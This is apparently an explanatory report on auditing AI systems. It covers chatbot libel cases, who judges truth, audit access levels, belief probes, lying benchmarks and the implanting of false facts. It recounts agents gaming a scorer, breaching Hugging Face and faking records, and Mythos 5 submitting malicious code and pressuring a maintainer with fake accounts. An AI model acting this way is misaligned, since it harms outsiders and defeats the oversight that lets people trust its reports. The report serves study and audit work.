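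OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, without web search. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, noyb found that the false story stopped appearing after an update, which it attributes to the new search function. Holmen therefore got some relief from a product change, not from an official order, and the underlying model might still produce the story with search switched off. Regulators have also been slow. When noyb filed for Holmen, a Polish complaint about ChatGPT had been waiting since September 2023, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025).

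A task force of European data-protection authorities that examined ChatGPT in 2024 said a general warning about a chatbot's mistakes doesn't satisfy the accuracy rule. American judges have given such warnings more weight.

### Libel and bad advice

Such warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's claim in Georgia. The judge ruled for the company on three grounds, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). One was that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact. The journalist established within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented the accusation, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. He could not prove this and received no damages.

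Robby Starbuck's case against Google has got further. He is suing over 22 statements that Google's chatbot made from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams refused in July to dismiss the case. At this stage, Delaware law required her to accept his allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. He says he warned Google's lawyers in writing before the chatbot made these statements, which could help him prove actual malice. Delaware law also doesn't require him to show that readers believed the statements. The judge left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later and has not found Google liable.

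Starbuck may struggle to prove how far the statements spread. He alleges that they reached 2,843,917 users, a figure he got from Google's AI. Google objects that he calls the chatbot a habitual liar but asks the court to accept its figure.

Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood. They settled in August 2025, and he then advised Meta on AI bias. A settlement like this can give one political activist a say in how a company corrects its model. A court would be unlikely to order such an arrangement, and nobody else can contest it.

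Section 230, a US law, usually gives websites immunity from lawsuits over what their users post. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that this immunity doesn't cover text a company's own AI generates.

Companies can also be liable for bad advice. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 because its chatbot had misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that he had lost money by relying on its answer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for such invented answers.

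Medical cases are harder to prove. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who says ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He will probably have to show that earlier treatment would have prevented it. The family of a 68-year-old who died after taking 60 mg of citalopram would also have difficulty proving causation, because people of that age often have heart trouble for other reasons.

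### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can sue companies for deceiving consumers without waiting for an injured person to come forward. In 2024 the Texas attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled. It paid no fine but agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises and to tell customers about known risks.

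If the case had gone to trial, Texas would have had to prove that the advertising was false or misleading, which it could have done without identifying any harmful summaries. Liability for misleading advertising is a useful check on accuracy claims, but it gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that advertises no error rate is harder to accuse of misstating it.

In a December 2025 letter, dozens of attorneys general asked leading AI companies to let independent auditors test models for sycophantic and delusional output, which would be a kind of content audit. They warned that harmful output might break state laws, but the letter itself could not compel the companies to agree.

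### Errors that nobody sues over

Lawsuits work best when a false statement has an identifiable victim, as it did for Walters and Holmen. Suppose instead that a chatbot's outdated advice leads a million people to waste $5 each. Together they lose $5 million, but none has a reason to hire a lawyer, and most will never learn that the advice was wrong. A class action can combine small claims, but a chatbot words each answer differently, so the claimants might struggle to show they had all relied on the same falsehood. Many of the outdated medical verdicts that Vladika and colleagues found would cause small losses spread across many people.

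The remedies are also narrow. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it reached certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison. A filter like this protects one complainant and inconveniences everyone else with the same name, but it doesn't make the model any less likely to generate false criminal allegations about other people.

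A general duty of truthfulness would cover errors that nobody complains about, since an auditor could look for them by sampling a model's answers. Evans and colleagues add that judging a statement is usually easier than tracing the harm it caused. However, such a duty would require someone to judge whether a model's statements are true.

### Who would decide what is true

Evans and colleagues consider capture of that body one of the main dangers of their proposal. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would become precedents. If the body also used AI systems it had previously certified as truthful, those systems could repeat its early mistakes long after the judges had left.

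Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, has already tried something similar with consumer-protection law. In July 2025 he demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey treated the ranking as a factual error that might deceive consumers, although it is a matter of opinion. A law against negligent falsehoods would give officials like him a stronger legal basis for such demands, at least where free-speech law did not stop them.

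The most important safeguard that Evans and colleagues propose is to let a system state almost any view if it adds suitable caveats. Evaluators would penalise only overconfident answers about the effect of minimum wages, for example. In March 2020 a chatbot could have told users that COVID-19 appeared to be airborne, provided it added that the World Health Organization disagreed. Evans and colleagues would treat a rule that banned an opinion whatever its caveats as a warning sign. Developers might respond by qualifying every sentence, though users would probably find that irritating and choose another product. Evaluators would still decide which caveats are sufficient, so this safeguard would limit their power but not remove it.

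Evaluators should also rely on evidence more than precedent, publish their reasoning in at least some cases, and revisit their judgments. They could cancel a penalty if the penalized statement turned out to be true. Penalties should rise steeply with the seriousness of the falsehood. The rules should not extend to human speech.

Evans and colleagues suggest having several evaluating bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. They acknowledge that with more bodies, somebody is more likely to capture at least one. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. There is about a 27% chance that at least one is captured, but only a 2.8% chance that two or more are. Several bodies therefore protect better than one if a penalty needs a majority, but worse if any of them can impose it alone. A government that appointed all three would defeat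 the safeguard, because their risks of capture would no longer be independent.

The democratic processes that Wachter and colleagues propose could make it harder for a small group to control what models should say. However, Wachter and colleagues criticise language models for treating the most common view as the truth, and a public vote on what models should say could have the same problem.

A duty limited to specialised products would avoid much of this difficulty. For example, a rule requiring a medical chatbot's answers to agree with existing drug labels would not need a new authority on what is true. Wachter and colleagues also find it easier to extend existing duties to systems built for one purpose, such as teaching, than to general-purpose models.

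Even an independent body would need evaluators at least as capable as the model in the subject they were judging. In 2021, Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of experts would outperform AI on almost any question, but they expected this to change. Evaluators who can't check a claim must either penalise it, and lose accurate information the model could provide, or accept it, and risk being deceived. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators would then have to check how developers had trained the model, or use already trusted AI systems to judge its statements.

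## The view that auditors should examine what models are disposed to do

Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, think that good training records aren't enough to predict what a model will do. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to do the work well, or it may learn to pass by any means available. The company's risk file could look the same in both cases, so these researchers want someone outside the company to test the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The EU's Code of Practice lists many of the same propensities but leaves most of the testing to developers.

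The main questions for auditors are whether a model deceives people, sabotages the work they give it, or ignores limits on what it may do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of the most advanced developers to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as pursuing the wrong goal, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors can examine all of this without assessing a model's political opinions, such as its views on abortion or the minimum wage.

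Examining what models are disposed to do avoids much of the dispute over who decides what is true. Suppose the hospital lets its chatbot order repeat prescriptions but forbids it to change a dose. An auditor can search the log for changed doses, using the hospital's own instruction as the standard. Someone would still have to judge harder cases, such as whether the chatbot should obey a nurse who tells it to hide an error from a doctor. These tests also wouldn't catch the citalopram error, in which the chatbot is honestly mistaken.

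### Why queries may not be enough

An auditor who can only put questions to a model cannot examine it rigorously, according to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They describe several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test questions, and attempts to provoke failures by trial and error |
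| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Better-aimed attempts to provoke failures |
| De facto white-box | An interface for running any analysis on the model, without a copy of its weights | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity, and the means to retrain the model | The strongest attacks, study of what the model represents, and a search for dormant abilities |
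| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Clues about where to look, and a way to trace faults to their causes |

A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so good answers to a set of questions can't prove that a fault is absent. Suppose an agent breaks its limits once in 10,000 tasks. An auditor who runs 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen, and would need about 30,000 tasks without a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than one in 10,000. If customers gave the agent a million tasks, it would break its limits about 100 times.

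Black-box tests can also mislead. A developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only the finished product may not be able to tell whether the model behaves well or a filter is blocking its bad output. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its answer, as Freedman and Toni also found.

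White-box access lets an auditor calculate which changes to an input will make the model more likely to fail, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for signs that it panders to users' politics. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple program to predict from the model's internal activity whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program does no better than chance, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, although the program may have been too weak to find the information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

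Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide what to test. An auditor who has read the company's test results can concentrate on what the company didn't test, and one who has the training data might find the old citalopram label in it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that outputs show how a system behaves in practice, that the same tests work on any model, and that black-box access carries less risk than deeper access. To audit a model's answers about drug doses, querying it is probably enough. Deeper access matters more when a model might detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, because its outputs are then poor evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

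### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit known flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions allowed it to use only one specified flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into that way, so many agents had a task they could not complete.

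*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, describes what happened next. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to leave messages on a shared system, and about 1,200 of them used this message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. They had also read that a scorer would check how they got each flag and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how the scorer worked, and they obtained private data from the company. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to fool, so they could have had full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

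A related problem had arisen only days earlier, on 4 July, when agents' heavy use of the same shared system caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of the system on 6 July and approved a restart on 7 July. A process auditor could have found proper records of the incident, the remedy and the approval. But by the evening of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

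A defender of process rules could reply that the procedure was poor. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and let them share a system that wasn't designed to keep users apart, and METR agrees that the nature of the test contributed to the behaviour. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack, but it would not have changed the agents' readiness to cheat, which could cause trouble again wherever isolation was weaker.

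### What the investigators could establish

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts showing each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

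To study motives, METR had AI tools read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label the reasons each agent had written down, which could be several. The tools found that 97 of the agents were interested in the scorer, 89 searched for solutions or records of other attempts, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. The counts for those two motives were close, but many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them.

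The remedy depends on why the agents broke in. OpenAI at first reported that its agents did so to steal solutions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. If that fully explained the break-in, the company could respond by guarding the answers better. But agents disposed to fool a scorer would probably look for another way to do it.

The evidence of what the agents did is stronger than the evidence of why they did it. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack joined it, even though METR found that agents recognised it as unethical and outside their task. The evidence on deception is more mixed. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts contained faked records of commands. But all the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, and when agents wrote about tampering, they wrote about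 fooling the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

METR did not have time to check the labels for motives carefully. It also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often accepted the attackers' view of their own conduct, and could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. The chains of thought may also omit or misstate the agents' reasons. METR's conclusion about motives is therefore a reasonable but provisional reading of the records.

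The investigators' access was almost the opposite of a black-box auditor's. They had detailed records of past behaviour but could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They therefore couldn't rerun the scenario with one detail changed, as Betley and colleagues did in their tests for bias, to see what made the agents join in. OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven agreed questions, which did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training had produced the behaviour. An auditor would need to know both to predict what the next model might do.

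### Tests before release and evaluators inside companies

Government institutes already test some models before release. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mainly to find out what the models could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development. In 2025 the British institute also looked for misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The companies took part voluntarily.

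Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants such testing to be compulsory. The Decoder describes a proposal for qualified outsiders to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk, much as American regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Of the four areas, loss of control is the most closely related to what a model is disposed to do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that each developer of advanced models should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

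Pre-release tests would probably have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An evaluator working inside the company could examine such a model while staff are using it.

Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which cites the attack as one of two reasons to slow AI development. The evaluators would have much the same access as employees. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei admits the company still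 chooses what to include.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development of the most advanced models. Amodei would not let companies use compliance as a defence against lawsuits, whereas Texas allows this defence for companies that follow NIST's guidance. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei about lawsuits but considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

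Anthropic has started giving outside evaluators access without waiting for a law. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team now had employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. METR has also asked all AI companies to keep systematic logs of their agents' misbehaviour. It would like independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the companies' investigations, and to examine how training produced the agents' motives.

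### Trade secrets and stolen weights

A developer that gives an auditor its model's weights risks losing control of the model, because anyone with a copy can run it and train away its safeguards. Casper and colleagues reply that the company could keep the weights on its servers and let auditors run their analyses through an interface, or have them work in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites on similar terms. Casper and colleagues also suggest that a company's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

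The interface is hard to build because some calculations that an auditor might reasonably request could let someone reconstruct the weights from the results. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the public needs to learn something from an audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

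Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. This is a reasonable compromise if the regulator has staff who can understand the evidence. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but someone other than the auditor and the company could challenge the conclusions.

### Too few auditors, and who pays them

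The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that one proposed framework relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist, and that developing both would take years. The small number of people doing this work so far supports the objection. Three people investigated 1,200 agents at OpenAI, and six are working inside Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and would let small auditors pool their expertise, but they consider audits at the two highest of their four assurance levels not yet technically feasible.

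AI can do some of the work. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis in six days at OpenAI, and says that people could not have read the transcripts in the time available. But this makes the audit depend on models that may have the faults the auditor is looking for. Using another company's model to read the transcripts would reduce that risk, though the two companies' models could share a fault.

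Coglianese and Lazer's warning about auditors whom firms select and pay applies here too, because an auditor can feel pressure from a company even without a fee. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but OpenAI supplied the AI analysis for free. METR says that it needs good relations with AI companies, and that not wanting to discourage them from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

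SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be an effective check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes this access as permanent, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.

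Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between an auditing job and an AI company. They want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for other ways to pay auditors and for a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

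These safeguards would make auditors more independent but would not give them a right of access. The European Commission already has one under the AI Act, though only for limited purposes. A US law based on Amodei's outline could also require companies to grant access, but it would have to settle who chooses the auditors, because a company that could pick its own would still have considerable influence over the result.

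## Whether language models have beliefs and values to audit

Even an independent auditor with full access to a model could find no beliefs or values in it, because it might not have any that are stable enough to count. If a chatbot's answer about the antidepressant citalopram changed with every rewording of the question, an auditor could record the answers but could not report any of them as the model's belief.

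### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask when a pattern in a model's internal activity should count as a belief. Researchers often search for such patterns with a probe, a small program that predicts from that activity alone whether the model treats a sentence as true. Because a probe may pick up something other than belief, Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for counting a pattern as a belief.

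Accuracy means that the pattern matches the truth on questions where the model should know the answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. Otherwise the pattern could not help explain why the model performs so well. But accuracy alone is a weak test. One early probe separated true sentences from false ones more than 80% of the time on a test set with no negative sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negative sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance.

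Coherence means that sentences with the same meaning get the same result. A model that treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also treat "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. An auditor can test this without knowing the right answer. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model won't treat both "even" and "odd" as true. Passing this test doesn't show that a probe has found the model's own beliefs, because a probe that had learned to detect what most Westerners believe could also pass.

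Uniformity means that the same pattern works across subjects, so a probe built with sentences about cities also works for sentences about drugs. Without uniformity, an auditor would need to know what a model believed about drugs before building a probe to detect those beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

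A model uses a pattern if it relies on that pattern when it produces text, which researchers can test by altering the pattern. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella into the rain rather than a newspaper. If a researcher shifts the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the belief.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets them well enough. The accuracy condition is awkward for auditors, who mostly want to find what a model gets wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest establishing a method on true beliefs before extending it to false ones. They preferred internal evidence because models in 2024 did little except produce text, but agents now carry out long tasks on computers, which gives auditors much more behaviour to examine.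 Auditors can also check coherence and use from the outside, as with the tablet count for citalopram.

### The view that a model only plays characters

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs or values to audit. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of a system's training with how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, but people still track the truth about many things because doing so is useful. A model could also track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

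In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful assistant, and what looks like the model's belief as part of the role. They give the example of twenty questions, where a human player thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a model need not have chosen one. If the user has the model redo its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers.

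On this view, an auditor's finding may apply to only one character. The hospital's model could give the current dose of citalopram as a pharmacist and the old one when writing dialogue for a doctor in 2005, and neither answer would be a mistake. But the hospital's chatbot plays much the same character for every patient. If that character gives 60 mg however the question is worded, and uses that dose to work out how many tablets to take, patients face the same danger whether the belief belongs to the model or to the role. The character view matters more if the model drops a claim as soon as someone challenges it. Researchers have tested whether models do this.

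### How firmly models hold implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues used three methods to put 24 false claims into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it a persuasive system prompt, a standing instruction given before the user's first message. They made targeted edits to the model. They also retrained it on 40,000 invented documents per claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers that all treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

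In everyday tasks, the prompted and retrained models both tended to act as though a claim were true. They differed when challenged. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and asked what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the retrained model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. In a separate experiment, having a retrained model reason for longer before answering made almost no difference.

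How firmly the retrained model believed a false claim depended on how plausible the claim was. It generally kept believing invented news events and subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. It more easily stopped believing claims that contradicted basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models, using a probe built from ordinary true and false statements. It classified most of the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false. It did the same for the prompted model, so an auditor using it could not tell a claim the model would abandon from one it would defend. In a smaller model, a probe designed to separate implanted falsehoods from truths caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's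 original training. Even when a probe identifies a claim as implanted, the model may still believe it, because the probe may have detected traces of the invented documents' style, which used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method between prompting and retraining. The researchers trained a model on documents that treated the facts listed in its prompt as true, hoping it would believe whatever the prompt listed. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from an ordinary prompt, but they gave way under repeated push-back more than those from retraining.

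The character view fits the prompted model well, since that model went along with a claim only until someone questioned it. It fits the retrained model less well, because instructions to drop the claim had little effect. The citalopram error resembles the retrained model's claim in that it is plausible and came from documents, so a chatbot that had learned it might well defend it to a doubtful patient. But the chatbot's training text would also have included the newer label, which could make the belief weaker than one learned from 40,000 documents that all agreed. The experiments covered only separate facts, and Slocum and colleagues caution that networks of connected beliefs, or values, may behave differently.

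### When a model contradicts its own belief

A model may have a belief and state the opposite. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test for this in *The MASK Benchmark* with 1,500 examples. They keep 500 of these private so that developers can't train on them. Each example pairs a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it.

To find the model's belief, the researchers ask it about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no questions, they also ask two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Otherwise, they record that it has no belief on the matter. They then compare the belief with what the model stated under pressure. A contradiction counts as a lie, but an evasive answer does not. They score accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts.

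*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In one, the model has already stated a falsehood and can repeat it or admit it. In another, the model is asked to continue a draft that contains false claims.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. Among ten leading models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). At least for those models, an auditor could not have taken good factual knowledge as a sign of honesty.

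On the character view, if a user asks a model to write a press statement for a company, a false sentence in it could be the company's lie and not the model's. Ren and colleagues tried to write situations in which the text would plausibly mislead someone, but they did not check the model's intent in each case. They point out that models afterwards reported having lied, though those reports come from the same models whose honesty is in doubt. Whose lie it is matters less for an audit of conduct, because the press statement misleads its readers either way.

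The method for finding beliefs also requires fairly little evidence. It relies on three to five matching answers, without a practical task or a challenge, which would not establish a belief by Slocum and colleagues' standards. Language models did the scoring, and their scores matched the researchers' own labels in 86% of the 150 examples the researchers checked, so roughly one in seven results could be wrong. Still, the "no belief" category is useful for audits because it lets the auditor avoid treating a model's guess as a conviction.

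### Preferences that fit a utility function

Values are harder to check than beliefs about facts, because there is usually no correct answer to compare them with. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistency instead. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

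They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that ranks the outcomes in line with the model's choices. Because the choices vary, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

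The larger the model, the better its choices fitted a utility function. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. These appeared in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers sampled, compared with a quarter for a model choosing at random. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

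Some of the apparent values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. It also seemed to value its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. If these findings are right, an audit could find values that the developer never intended and that the model's own statements do not reveal.

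### Values that change with the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are much more sceptical in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format. They reversed the order of the possible answers in some versions and asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number in others. The average opinions in 15 countries differ by a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing the format often moved the models' answers by more than that. A researcher could therefore place a model closer to the views of one country or another just by rearranging the options.

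Khan and colleagues also tested models' preferences indirectly. They used GPT-4o to rewrite job applicants' cover letters to sound, for instance, more individualist or more collectivist, and then had models compare the versions. The apparent preferences again depended heavily on how the researchers presented the choice. A model's position on some cultural questions also poorly predicted its position on others. Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they let a model answer that it was indifferent.

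Both sets of results can be true. Suppose a model chooses x over y 90% of the time when x comes first, but only 50% of the time when it comes second. Mazeika and colleagues would average the two and record a 70% preference for x. A survey that always put x second would show no preference. If the order affects every pair in much the same way, the averages can form a consistent ranking even though individual answers change with the order.

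A forced choice can also make a weak preference look strong. To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues model the utility of saving N people from a country as

U(N) = a ln N + b

where *a* measures how much the number of people matters and *b* depends on the country. Suppose *a* is 0.1 for both countries and *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan. Ten American lives would then equal one Japanese life, since 0.1 × ln 10 is 0.23. But with variances of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time. The ten-to-one rate would come largely from the model's indifference to the number of people, not from a strong preference between nationalities. That would also be a bad trait in a model that set priorities for emergency aid, but its developer would need to correct a different fault.

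Research from 2026 supports parts of both positions. Freedman and Toni successfully predicted models' choices, which suggests that models choose in regular ways. *Knowing But Not Doing* found only a weak match between models' declared values and their choices, a reason to trust choices more than questionnaires. Neither result shows whether a model's choices still fit a full utility function when it can decline to choose.

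### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

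In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the project. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

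If that mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

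After about four such statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack as often as before, including in all 25 runs with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

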